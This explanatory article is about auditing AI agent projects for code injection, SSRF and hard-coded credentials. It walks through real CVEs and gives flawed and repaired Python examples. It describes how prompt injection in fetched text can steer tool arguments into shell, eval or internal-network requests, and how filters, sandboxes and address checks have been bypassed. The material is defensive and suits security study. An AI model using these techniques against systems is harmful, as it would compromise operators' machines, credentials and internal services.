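# Auditing open-source AI agent projects for code injection, server-side request forgery and hard-coded credentials

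## What does a security audit of an agent project look at?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software does this by calling tools, which are functions that search a database, open a web page, write a file or run a command. Much of this software is open source, so anyone can build on it or search it for security flaws. A security audit is a systematic search for such flaws. It covers the code around the model and the configuration files that ship with it, but mostly not the model itself.

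Auditors look for many kinds of flaw, among them these:

- *Eval injection* lets outside text run as program code. The name comes from `eval`, a function in Python and other languages that executes whatever text it receives.
- *Server-side request forgery* (SSRF) lets an outsider choose an address that a server then contacts, possibly one inside a private network.
- A *hard-coded credential* is a password, key or token that sits in source code or in a configuration file that ships with the project.

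### One request, from the user's text to the machine

Microsoft (2026) built a small hotel finder to demonstrate a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework (a library for building agents). A request to a program like this takes the following path:

1. A user types "Find hotels in Paris".
2. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the user's text and a description of each tool, which consists of a name, a short text and a list of arguments. Retrieved documents and notes from earlier sessions may go in as well.
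3. The model replies with a structured request to call `search_hotels` with `city` set to "Paris".
4. The software parses that reply into a function name and arguments.
5. The tool handler, meaning the code that runs when something calls the tool, takes over. In the hotel finder it filters the stored hotels by city and then compares them with the query by similarity of meaning.
6. The result goes back into the model's input, and the model either answers the user or asks for another tool.

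By step 5, the city is text that a model produced after reading everything in the prompt, so it may not be a city name. The hotel finder's handler inserted that text into a line of Python and ran the line, so an attacker could put a command where "Paris" belonged and start a program on the machine with a single prompt. In Microsoft's view, the model had worked as intended by turning language into tool calls, and the fault lay in the code that accepted the result without checking it. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw.

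Step 6 matters because the attacker doesn't have to be the user. The model reads the text of a web page or email that one tool fetches before it fills in the arguments for the next tool, so whoever wrote that text can influence those arguments.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface, and the programs that offer tools this way are called MCP servers. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a client on the agent's side requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and argument lists. The client then sends a structured call, either to a process on the same machine or over the web. The server checks the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and returns the result. However, a check only that a `city` argument is text will accept any text. *MCPGuard* also notes that some servers skip proper validation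 and put raw arguments straight into `eval` or a system command.

### Who runs the software, and with what privileges

The same coding mistake does more or less damage depending on where the code runs.

| Kind of project | Who runs it | What it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent framework, such as Semantic Kernel, LangChain or CrewAI | A developer, inside an application of their own | Whatever the developer allows that application |
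| Complete local agent, such as OpenClaw or Nanobot | An end user, on their own machine | Everything that user can reach, including files, browser and stored passwords |
| MCP server | A user locally, or an operator on a remote host | Whatever its account can reach, plus any services it holds keys for |
| Skill (an add-on that an agent loads) | The agent that loads it | Often as much as the agent itself, unless a sandbox confines it |

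*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits the source code of OpenClaw and stresses the difference between the first two rows. With a framework, a developer decides what the finished program may do. A local agent comes as a finished program and runs with the full privileges of whoever starts it. All its parts share those privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one of them. A framework flaw is dangerous for a different reason, which is that it can recur in many applications built on it. Semantic Kernel, one such framework, had over 27,000 stars on GitHub.

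Whether a skill is malicious is a separate question from whether the agent loads it safely. Zhang and colleagues point out that a harmless skill can still cause trouble if, for example, the agent runs the skill's setup code before checking permissions.

An audit also has to establish which functions the model can call. A second flaw in Semantic Kernel involved a helper function that copied files to the user's machine from the isolated sandbox where Semantic Kernel ran Python code. In the .NET version, the helper was mistakenly marked as a tool for the model, so a model under an attacker's influence could choose where on the machine to save a file. The developers fixed this mainly by removing the marker, and they added checks on file paths for programmers who call the function directly.

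### Source, sink and guard

This tool handler, an invented one, counts the lines in a file by passing a command to the shell, the program that executes typed commands:

```python
@tool
def count_lines(filename: str) -> str:
    """Count the lines in a text file."""
    command = "wc -l -- " + filename
    return subprocess.getoutput(command)
```

A *source* is a point where data that an attacker may control enters the program. Here it is the argument `filename`, because the model fills it in. A *sink* is an operation that does harm if such data reaches it, in this case the shell call in the last line. A *guard* is a check or transformation between the two that makes the data safe. This handler has no guard, so the shell would treat any shell syntax in the filename as part of the command. Changing one line repairs that:

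```python
    command = "wc -l -- " + shlex.quote(filename)
```

`shlex.quote` wraps the value so that the shell reads all of it as a single filename. The guard suits this sink and this danger only. It does nothing to keep the tool inside a permitted folder, which would take a separate check. (Opening the file in Python and counting the lines there would get rid of the shell call altogether, and is probably the better repair.)

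*Taint analysis* means tracing whether data from a source can reach a sink without passing a guard. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that does this for Python agents. The scanner treats function arguments, model replies and incoming web requests as sources, and looks for routes from them to sinks such as `eval`, `subprocess.run` or a database query. A finding inside a tool handler starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. If there is a guard, the scanner multiplies the confidence by 0.20. This lowers a tool-handler finding to 0.18, which is below the cutoff of 0.30, so the scanner suppresses it.

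Agent Audit also counts Python's `isinstance`, which checks a value's type, as a guard. That seems lenient, since a value confirmed to be text can still contain a command. The scanner follows data only within a single function, so it can't track a value passed from one function to another.

An audit's findings depend heavily on which inputs it treats as untrusted sources. Taint analysis for web applications usually starts from the parameters of web requests. For local agents, Zhang and colleagues propose a longer list in their OpenClaw audit, including retrieved documents, tool outputs, stored memory, skill descriptions and files in the user's workspace.

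### Misleading the model and mishandling a value

*Prompt injection* is text in the model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a flaw in how a program builds its prompts, which leads the model to confuse the developer's directives with outside text. Injection in the code happens later, when the program mishandles a value, as `count_lines` does. The shell behaves the same way whoever supplied the filename.

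An attacker can use prompt injection to carry out code injection. For example, a web page might contain hidden text asking the agent to count the lines of a file whose name contains shell commands. If the model complies, that is prompt injection. If the handler then pastes the name into a shell command, that is code injection. The attacker needs both. In one real case listed by MITRE, prompt injection made a framework fetch data from an arbitrary address, which amounts to SSRF. In another, a library that writes database queries ran an attacker's Python instead of code to draw a chart.

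Some records classify a flaw as both command injection and prompt injection. One example is a November 2026 entry for Kiro Web, an Amazon service, on CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page. An attacker could run commands in a subscriber's hosted development environment, but only if the agent ran on certain models and repeated crafted content back to the user.

The distinction matters most for repairs. Semantic Kernel's developers fixed the hotel-finder vulnerability without changing any model. An attacker can still manipulate the model, but the value that reaches the filter no longer runs as arbitrary code. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends to backend functions. Prompt injection is harder to fix. MITRE observes that a model often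 cannot tell which instructions are malicious, and advises running each test several times because the model's answers vary.

Code injection and SSRF can also occur without a misled model. If a remote MCP server accepts calls from anyone, an attacker can skip the agent and send a filename directly to the handler. In April 2026, attackers similarly exploited a language-model toolkit that would fetch images from arbitrary addresses. They used it to scan for open network ports, according to MITRE's *CWE-918*.

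Attackers may also be able to reach a service that listens only on the user's own machine. In a later post on AutoGen Studio, Microsoft (2026) warned that if an agent browses untrusted pages and can also talk to privileged local services, attackers may get in through the local connection. These services therefore need their own authentication and isolation. The developers fixed the flaw in AutoGen Studio before the affected part was included in a release on the Python Package Index.

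The same audits also look for hard-coded credentials, which are secrets stored in a project's files. In an open-source project, everyone can read those files. This is not an injection flaw, because no outside value travels to a sink. MITRE's *CWE-798* places the weakness under weak credentials and improper authentication. Credentials accounted for 12 of the 42 flaws in the test set for Agent Audit.

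### How published flaws get their names and scores

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (*CWE*), a catalogue of weakness types. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, has 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Eval injection is CWE-95, SSRF is CWE-918 and hard-coded credentials are CWE-798. All three predate the agent era. MITRE's *CWE-95* dates from 2006, and the SSRF entry from 2013.

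In April 2026 MITRE published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a selection of 17 weaknesses. Four are specific to AI, including prompt injection. The other 13 occur in all kinds of software and include eval injection and SSRF. Hard-coded credentials are not in the selection. MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common weaknesses like these 13.

A *CVE* number identifies one published flaw, while a CWE number identifies a type of flaw. For example, CVE-2026-96893, from October 2026, identifies a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The record, which GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2026) page reproduces, lists the affected versions, classifies the flaw as CWE-1427 and gives GitLab as the body that assigned the CVE number.

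An *advisory* is a public notice that describes a flaw and usually tells users which version fixes it. Zhang and colleagues counted 602 advisories published by OpenClaw alone between January 31 and May 15, 2026.

Advisories often come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 is low. Of the 446 OpenClaw advisories for which the auditors could recover usable source code, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The score describes the flaw in general, but what an attacker would gain on a given machine also depends on which files and keys the agent can reach there.

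### Ways of auditing, and how to grade them

In a static audit, a program analyzes the source code without running it. In a dynamic audit, testers run the project and feed it hostile input to see what it does. In a manual audit, a person reads the code and works out what an attacker could do with it.

The right method depends on the flaw. MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective for eval injection and SSRF, where the analysis can trace a path through the code. For prompt injection, it recommends dynamic testing and a design review. MITRE notes that experts disagree about how well automated tools find hard-coded passwords that a program uses to authenticate its own users.

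*Recall* is the share of real flaws that a scanner reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real flaws. Agent Audit's developers tested it on their own test set, which contains 42 known flaws. It made 46 reports, of which 40 were correct and 6 were false alarms, so its recall was 95% (40 of 42) and its precision was 87% (40 of 46). Both figures are needed because a scanner that made a single correct report on that test set would have perfect precision but a recall of about 2%.

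Measuring recall requires a complete list of a project's flaws, which nobody has for a live project. Researchers instead measure it against flaws they planted or flaws already disclosed. Precision is easier to estimate because a person can check a sample of the reports by hand.

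## How does text written by a model end up running as code?

Suppose a developer wants an agent to do exact arithmetic and gives it a calculator. The shortest version in Python passes the model's text straight to `eval`:

```python
@tool
def calculate(expression: str) -> str:
    """Work out an arithmetic expression."""
    return str(eval(expression))
```

`eval` accepts any Python expression, not just the kind the developer assumed the model would send, such as `(19.99 * 3) / 2`. An expression can also call functions, load modules and look up the properties of objects. The word "arithmetic" in the tool's description only guides the model, and Python doesn't check that the input is arithmetic.

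The expression runs inside the agent's own process with that process's permissions, so it can read any file the agent can read, including any that contain keys, and can start other programs or open network connections. An outsider may have influenced what the model wrote, as with the hotel finder's city.

The repaired version never calls `eval`:

```python
OPERATORS = {
    ast.Add: operator.add, ast.Sub: operator.sub,
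    ast.Mult: operator.mul, ast.Div: operator.truediv,
    ast.USub: operator.neg,
}

def evaluate(node):
    if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
        return OPERATORS[type(node.op)](evaluate(node.left), evaluate(node.right))
    if isinstance(node, ast.UnaryOp) and type(node.op) in OPERATORS:
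        return OPERATORS[type(node.op)](evaluate(node.operand))
    raise ValueError("only numbers and + - * / are allowed")

@tool
def calculate(expression: str) -> str:
    """Work out an arithmetic expression."""
    if len(expression) > 200:
        raise ValueError("expression too long")
    return str(evaluate(ast.parse(expression, mode="eval").body))
```

`ast.parse` turns the text into a tree of its grammatical parts without running any of it. `evaluate` then walks the tree and does the sums itself. It knows about numbers, operations on two values and minus signs. A function call is none of these, so it raises an error, and the developer never had to list anything dangerous. (Powers are missing on purpose, because a short expression with stacked powers can tie up a machine for a very long time.)

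This mistake is about as old as agent frameworks. In 2023, LangChain's LLMMathChain had a model translate a math question into Python and then ran the Python (CVE-2023-29374). PALChain, also part of LangChain, ran short programs that the model wrote to solve word problems (CVE-2023-36258). Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to the reference list in the Agent Audit paper. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the LLMMathChain flaw for that paper's test set and also drew on patterns from production agent code, including a calculator tool that used `eval` with no sandbox.

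### Why banning dangerous words is a weak repair

Developers who see the risk often keep `eval` and filter its input. Semantic Kernel did this in the search function behind the hotel finder (CVE-2026-26030). The filter parsed the search condition into a tree and rejected it unless it was a single `lambda` (a small unnamed function) and contained no name from a list of dangerous ones. Conditions that passed ran with Python's built-in functions removed.

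Microsoft's researchers bypassed all of these checks. Some of the names they needed were not on the list of blocked names. Their code sat inside a valid `lambda`, so it passed the structural check. Removing the built-in functions did not stop the code because it never used one directly.

Emptying Python's built-ins removes some names, but the objects behind them still exist. Every Python value has a link to its type, types have links to other types, and a chain of these links can lead back to functions that load modules or start programs. A list of banned words has a similar weakness, because Python offers many ways to write the same harmful operation and an attacker needs only one that the developer missed.

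The fix mostly replaces the blocklist with an allowlist of a few constructs, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and a few functions. The only bare name it accepts is the `lambda`'s own parameter. It keeps a blocklist of dangerous attributes as an extra layer.

Someone may have exploited the flaw before the upgrade, so Microsoft advises operators to check the period when the vulnerable version was running for unexpected programs or outbound connections started by the agent's process. If they find any, they should treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential the agent could reach.

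Langroid, another agent framework, went through three rounds of this with one tool. The tool answers questions about tables by having a model write an expression for pandas, a Python library for tabular data, and then evaluating that expression.

- In May 2025 the developers responded to a code injection flaw with a filter against "the most common attack vectors" and some warnings in the documentation, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.
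- In February 2026 a new advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026), reported that attackers could bypass the filter and run code.
- In July 2026 came CVE-2026-54769, with the maximum score of 10. MITRE's *Langroid* (2026) traces it to a mode in which the tool gave `eval` an empty dictionary of local variables, as a sandbox. But Python finds its built-in functions through the *global* variables, and puts them there automatically unless the programmer prevents it. Version 0.65.2 fixes the flaw.

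So Langroid left the built-in functions in place and Semantic Kernel removed them, and attackers could run code in both.

Neither of these `eval` flaws is labelled CWE-95, the category for eval injection, so auditors who search for past cases by that label will miss them. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) uses the broader CWE-94, code injection, and so does the July record for Langroid. Labels can also be wrong. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists confusion over the sink or interpreter among six recurring errors.

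### Shell commands

A shell that receives a command as one string has to work out for itself where the command ends, which parts are arguments and whether a second command follows. Text from outside can shift those boundaries. Quoting the value, as in the repaired line counter, prevents this. It is sounder still to leave the shell out:

```python
    # Flawed: the shell parses the filename along with the command
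    subprocess.run("wc -l -- " + filename, shell=True)

    # Repaired: the program and its arguments travel separately
    subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", filename])
```

The repaired line passes the operating system a program name and a list of arguments. No shell reads the filename, so shell syntax in it has no effect. The `--` marks the end of the options, so `wc` treats a filename that starts with a dash as a filename.

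Agents that offer the model a general shell tool can't use this repair directly, because the model writes the whole command. Their developers tend to filter that command instead. The filter in the ag2 framework missed some of the characters that separate one command from the next (CVE-2026-113663). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026), a page from a threat-tracking service, gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and names version 1.1.1 of ag2 as the fix. It lists no fixed version for `autogen`, a second affected package. The flaw is labeled CWE-78 (command injection) and CWE-184 (an incomplete list of forbidden inputs).

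MS-Agent, a framework from ModelScope, had much the same problem. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, found that its shell tool relied on a list of forbidden text patterns that attackers could get around (CVE-2026-2256). The security company Adversa AI surveyed the command filters of 11 open-source agents in 2026 and found that 10 failed because the filter and the shell interpreted the same text differently (SC Media, *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*, 2026).

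A list of permitted commands can fail for the same reason. Network-AI, a program that coordinates agents, had such a list, which its security documentation described as the main control against a compromised agent. According to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the program compared the whole command string with patterns such as "`git` followed by anything" and then passed that string to a shell, so "anything" could include a second command. Since version 5.9.1, Network-AI splits the string into arguments itself, rejects unquoted characters that have a special meaning in the shell, and runs the command without a shell.

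These failures suggest that a guard should permit only what the developer knows to be safe, and should check the same structure that will run. Semantic Kernel's old filter checked the parsed code but used a blocklist, while Network-AI used an allowlist but checked raw text.

Even a guard that meets both requirements can allow too much. Network-AI's documented patterns also allowed `node` followed by anything. Because `node` runs JavaScript programs, an agent with that permission can run any JavaScript, with or without a shell.

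### SQL, templates, saved objects and imports

The same confusion between data and instructions occurs at several other sinks. Here are invented examples:

| Operation | Flawed | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database query | `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = '" + city + "'")` | `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = ?", (city,))` |
| Text template | `Template("Dear " + name).render()` | `Template("Dear {{ name }}").render(name=name)` |
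| Saved object | `pickle.loads(data)` | `json.loads(data)`, followed by a check of each field |
| Import | `importlib.import_module(name)` | `PLUGINS[name]`, where `PLUGINS` is a fixed table of modules |

The flawed query puts the city directly into the developer's SQL, so the database parses both as one statement. The repaired query passes the city as a *bound parameter*, a value kept separate from the statement, so the database never parses the city as SQL.

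Bound parameters help only when the model supplies just a value. Langroid also has an agent for which the model writes the entire SQL statement, and until version 0.63.0 the agent simply ran it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), an attacker who influenced the model could run programs on the database server if the agent's database account had the necessary privileges. The attacker's text could arrive in data the database returned.

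Langroid now parses each SQL statement and by default allows only `SELECT`, which reads data. It also blocks some dangerous patterns, and developers can turn these restrictions off for deployments they trust. A `SELECT` can still read every table the account can read, so it is worth giving the agent an account with access to very little.

Template engines fill in placeholders in a text, and these placeholders can often look up attributes and call functions. If a program pastes a model's text into the template itself, the engine will execute any placeholders in that text, whereas it only inserts text that the program passes in as a value.

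Python's `pickle` format stores objects so that a program can rebuild them later. The stored data can specify functions for Python to call during the rebuilding, so loading a hostile file can run code before the program has checked the contents. An agent that saves its memory or session state this way is at risk if anyone else can alter the file. JSON holds only plain data such as text, numbers and lists, but the program still has to check those values before acting on them.

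Importing a Python module runs its top-level code. If a model can write files and choose which module the agent imports, it may be able to get its own code run. Zhang and colleagues also included this case in their test set, with agents that modify themselves through dynamic imports. A fixed table of allowed modules limits the model to those the developer picked in advance.

### Langflow and the sink that stayed

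`exec` runs whole programs, while `eval` runs a single expression. A calculator needs only a tiny part of Python, so a restricted parser suits it well. A tool that must run arbitrary programs can't be restricted this way, so some developers instead try to control who can submit programs.

Langflow, an open-source visual builder for agent workflows now published by IBM, lets users add components written in Python. Its server has an endpoint that checks whether this code is valid, and in 2025 a flaw in that endpoint let people without an account run code on the server (CVE-2025-3248).

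The address came up again in July 2026. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0 passed submitted code to `exec` without a sandbox, so any logged-in user could run system commands with the server's full privileges. The score was 9.9. Requiring a login had reduced the number of people who could reach the sink, but the sink was still there. For checking syntax, Python doesn't need to run the code at all:

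```python
    exec(code)        # Flawed: checks the code by running it
    ast.parse(code)   # Repaired: checks the syntax only
```

More flaws in Langflow followed within months. In August, IBM disclosed three that allowed code execution (Security NEXT, 2026, *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性*). One, an eval injection in the processing of workflow templates, let a logged-in user bypass a setting that disables custom components. By September 1, attackers were exploiting another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which let them run Python without logging in (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*).

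Langflow had an automatic login, on by default, that gave anonymous visitors a session with full administrator rights, according to an October 28 IBM bulletin summarized in Trent's *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026). Earlier fixes had shortened the life of the session tokens, but the server still issued them. The bulletin also disclosed another code injection flaw that attackers could exploit without an account. Version 1.13.0 fixes both, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026).

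### When running code is the purpose of the tool

A flaw in PythonTools and ShellTools, two components of the agent framework Agno, received a CVE number in August 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-37003* (2026) describes it as remote code execution through prompt injection, because the components pass arguments written by a model to `exec` and `subprocess.run` without sanitizing them.

Running model-written code without sanitizing it is a real danger, but it is hard to say what sanitizing would mean for a tool like PythonTools. A developer who adds it to an agent presumably wants the agent to run Python, and a filter strict enough to make the code harmless would make the tool nearly useless.

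The calculator is much easier to judge, because people who install a calculator haven't agreed to let it start programs. For a tool that openly runs code, an auditor can check what limits the project promised and whether they hold.

Semantic Kernel's second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker run code on the user's machine without breaking the cloud sandbox for the model's Python code. The .NET version had mistakenly exposed a file-copying helper that the model could call. Microsoft showed that an attacker could use the helper to save a file in a folder from which Windows starts programs at the next sign-in.

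MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-22, a failure to restrict file paths to a permitted folder, and lists 1.71.0 as the fixed version. Microsoft found a similar problem with the upload function in both the Python and .NET versions. The function accepted any local path, so a misled model could copy private files from the machine into the sandbox. An audit of a sandboxed tool therefore has to cover every function that moves data into or out of the sandbox, as well as the one that runs code.

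By this standard, Langflow's custom components are a feature when an authorized user runs them, but it is a flaw if an anonymous visitor can run them, or if a user can still run them after an administrator has turned them off.

Agno's case is less clear, because a project that promises no isolation breaks no promise by running a model's code directly on the machine. Much depends on how people deploy it. ShellTools may be reasonable on a disposable virtual machine with a developer watching, but it would be reckless in an unattended agent that reads web pages on a server full of customer data. Maintainers sometimes reject reports like this one as intended behavior, which is a reasonable argument for a tool whose name makes its purpose plain. But an operator who runs the unattended agent is in danger whether or not anyone calls it a flaw.

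A code tool is much safer if it runs programs in a container or virtual machine that holds no keys and contains only the files needed for the task. The container or virtual machine should have limits on time and memory, and no network access unless the task requires it. Starting a second process is not enough, because that process normally has the same access to files as the agent that started it. Leaving the tool off by default also helps, because a developer then has to decide to turn it on.

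## How does a tool that fetches web pages expose internal services?

An agent that answers questions about web pages needs a tool to download them. The shortest version in Python looks harmless:

```python
@tool
def fetch_page(url: str) -> str:
    """Fetch a public web page and return its text."""
    return requests.get(url, timeout=10).text
```

The tool sends its requests from the machine where the agent runs. If that machine is a server inside a company's network, it can open pages that the company's firewall blocks outsiders from reaching, such as an admin page at a private address. An attacker can use server-side request forgery (SSRF) to reach such a page by getting the model to call `fetch_page` with its address. The server then makes the request from inside the network, and the tool returns the page.

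*Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a chapter in a University of Wisconsin security textbook, gives two reasons why this helps an attacker. Services behind a firewall often have authentication turned off because their owners assume that no outsider can connect. If a service does require authentication, the server may supply it automatically.

### What lies within reach

The most valuable target is often the cloud provider's metadata service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer one at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from inside a cloud machine. Programs on the machine use it to look up settings and get temporary credentials for other cloud services. In 2019 an attacker used SSRF to get such credentials at the bank Capital One, in a breach that exposed data on more than 100 million people.

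How much an attacker can get depends on the version of the metadata service. Amazon's newer version, IMDSv2, requires a session token that a program must first obtain through a different kind of request, so a plain page fetcher gets no credentials. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for MarkItDown, a document converter, that exposed Amazon credentials on machines still using the old version. A tool that lets the model choose a request's method and headers removes much of the newer version's protection.

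The tool can also reach services on the machine it runs on. Databases, admin panels and development servers often listen on 127.0.0.1, the *loopback* address that a machine uses to contact itself, and many of them require no password. Services on other machines in the private network may be just as unprotected.

An attacker can do damage without seeing any response. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that error messages can reveal how an internal network is laid out, and that some requests change data on the service that receives them.

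### Why agents have so many ways in

An ordinary web application may have one or two features that contact an address a user supplies. An agent can easily have five:

| Feature | What it requests | Who may influence the address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page fetcher | A page the model wants to read | Anyone whose text the model reads |
| Document loader | A file to search or summarize | The same people, or a user |
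| Image loader | A picture to upload or describe | The same people, or a user |
| Webhook | A notice to another program that something has happened | Whoever sets up the task |
| Configurable model endpoint | An answer from a language model | Whoever can change the settings |

The first three are the most exposed, because an attacker may not need access to the agent. In mcp-markdownify-server, a crafted prompt could make three conversion tools contact an address the attacker chooses and return the response, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025). SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54549* describes SSRF in a meta-ads-mcp tool for uploading advertising images.

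Model endpoints are easier to overlook because they look like configuration. *Centralized SSRF Prevention* (2026), a design document from a small open-source project, lists the project's outbound calls and rates the unchecked addresses for three model providers as high risks. Someone who can change such an address can point it at an internal service, or at their own server to collect the prompts and probably the API key.

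An MCP client can be at risk before the agent calls any tool. When the client logs in to a remote MCP server, it requests the login location from that server and then fetches the addresses in the reply. A malicious server can make the client fetch internal addresses by including them in the reply.

### When fetching any address is the purpose

A tool that fetches web pages can expose internal services when nothing limits which destinations it can reach. The call `requests.get(url)` is the tool's intended function, so it doesn't look wrong the way `eval` does in a calculator. Taint analysis can't separate safe fetchers from unsafe ones, since it will trace the model's argument to the request in both. Checking permission to call the tool doesn't help either, because fetching an internal page is still a permitted call. The limit on destinations may exist outside the repository, in a firewall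 rule or a container's settings.

As with code tools, a project's own description of a tool helps an auditor decide whether a request crosses a security boundary. The auth-fetch-mcp server fetches pages behind a login. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44918 · Npm · Auth-Fetch-Mcp*, its tool descriptions lead users to expect "public SaaS web pages", so a request to an internal host crosses that boundary.

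Maintainers may not consider this a flaw. According to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*, Microsoft rejected the researchers' report of a related problem in MarkItDown, involving local files, as working as intended. This defense is weaker for a page fetcher than for a tool that openly runs code, because hardly anyone who installs a page fetcher wants it to read cloud credentials, and blocking internal addresses would not inconvenience most users.

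In *Add host allowlisting and IP blocking to Fetch server*, Hungerford (2025) proposed that the MCP project's own fetch server block private addresses unless a developer starts it with an option that allows them.

Testing a running server also helps, because the test covers the network as well as the code. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a scanner that sends three requests through a fetch tool: one to a harmless outside page, one to a page that redirects to a restricted address, and one directly to the metadata service. If a restricted address responds, the scanner reports the server as vulnerable. Syed has tried the scanner only on test servers built to contain the flaw.

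### Three guards for one tool

The simplest guard compares the text of the address with a list:

```python
INTERNAL = ("localhost", "127.", "10.", "192.168.", "169.254.")

    # In fetch_page, before the request
    if urlsplit(url).hostname.startswith(INTERNAL):
        raise ValueError("internal address")
```

This list omits one private range (172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255) and all of IPv6, the newer address system. It also blocks `10.example.com`, which could be a legitimate public site. A longer list wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that a domain name doesn't show which address it points to, and its owner can point it at 127.0.0.1.

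Numeric addresses can also be written in several ways. Version 3.0.1 of auth-fetch-mcp checked for private addresses but missed loopback addresses written in an IPv6 form. Node.js rewrote the address in hexadecimal before the check, which did not recognize that form, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-49857 Detail*.

The guard in another server, mcp-fetch, looked up bracketed IPv6 addresses as hostnames, found nothing, and reported the target as safe (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347*). A guard should reject any address it can't interpret.

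In PraisonAI, an agent framework, the code that checked a URL and the library that sent the request could extract different hosts from that URL, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-q9pw-vmhh-384g*.

A better guard looks up the name and checks the numeric addresses that come back:

```python
def public_address(host):
    """Look up a name and return a public address for it."""
    found = [entry[4][0] for entry in socket.getaddrinfo(host, 443)]
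    if not all(ipaddress.ip_address(a).is_global for a in found):
        raise ValueError("internal address")
    return found[0]

    # In fetch_page
    public_address(urlsplit(url).hostname)
    return requests.get(url, timeout=10).text
```

Now a domain that points at 127.0.0.1 fails the check. But `fetch_page` doesn't reuse the address it checked, so `requests` looks up the name again. An attacker who runs the domain's name server can return a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second, which is called *DNS rebinding*.

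Redirects are an easier way around the guard because they need no careful timing. A web server can answer a request by sending the client to another address, and `requests` follows redirects automatically. The attacker only needs a public page that redirects to an internal one. Miggo's *CVE-2025-65513* describes this flaw in fetch-mcp, and GitLab's *GHSA-6h9p-93hq-q7h6* (2026) in PraisonAI's web-scraping tools.

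The third version connects to the address it has checked, and starts over after every redirect:

```python
@tool
def fetch_page(url: str) -> str:
    """Fetch a public web page and return its text."""
    for _ in range(5):
        parts = urlsplit(url)
        if parts.scheme != "https" or parts.port not in (None, 443):
            raise ValueError("only https on the standard port")
        pool = urllib3.HTTPSConnectionPool(
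            public_address(parts.hostname), server_hostname=parts.hostname)
        path = (parts.path or "/") + ("?" + parts.query if parts.query else "")
        page = pool.request("GET", path, headers={"Host": parts.hostname},
                            redirect=False, timeout=10)
        location = page.get_redirect_location()
        if not location:
            return page.data.decode("utf-8", "replace")
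        url = urljoin(url, location)
    raise ValueError("too many redirects")
```

The connection goes directly to an IP address, so there is no second lookup for an attacker to exploit. `server_hostname` keeps the original name for the certificate check, which would otherwise fail. Requiring HTTPS on the standard port also blocks most databases and admin panels, along with the few sites that still offer only plain HTTP.

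This guard still depends on a correct definition of "internal". The MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers, checked addresses when it connected, but it relied on the standard library of the Go language to recognize private ones. According to GCVE (2026), versions before 1.7.7 could therefore contact several kinds of IPv6 address that the check should have refused. Some of these carry an older IPv4 address inside them, which may be a private one. (Python's `is_global` has a similar gap, since it accepts one such range, used for NAT64.)

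An address check also misses internal services that have public addresses. Some companies run services that accept connections only from their own servers, which may include the agent's server.

The guard protects only the requests that pass through this function. A browser tool makes many other requests, because a page loads images and scripts, and the scripts can contact other addresses. Syed cites a public report of SSRF in Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which controls a browser. The reported impact includes access to sites where the user is already logged in.

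### CrewAI's three repairs

On March 30, CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) disclosed four flaws in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents (VU#221883). The SSRF flaw, CVE-2026-2286, was in the tools that search documents and web pages for material to give the model. These tools did not properly validate addresses supplied while the agent was running, so an attacker could read content from internal and cloud services. The other three flaws allowed code execution or file reading, and an attacker who could influence the agent's input could combine all four.

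CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the first repair to April 7. Version 1.14.0 added a shared function, `validate_url`, which more than 20 tools now use. On May 20 the company told CERT/CC that current releases fixed all four flaws.

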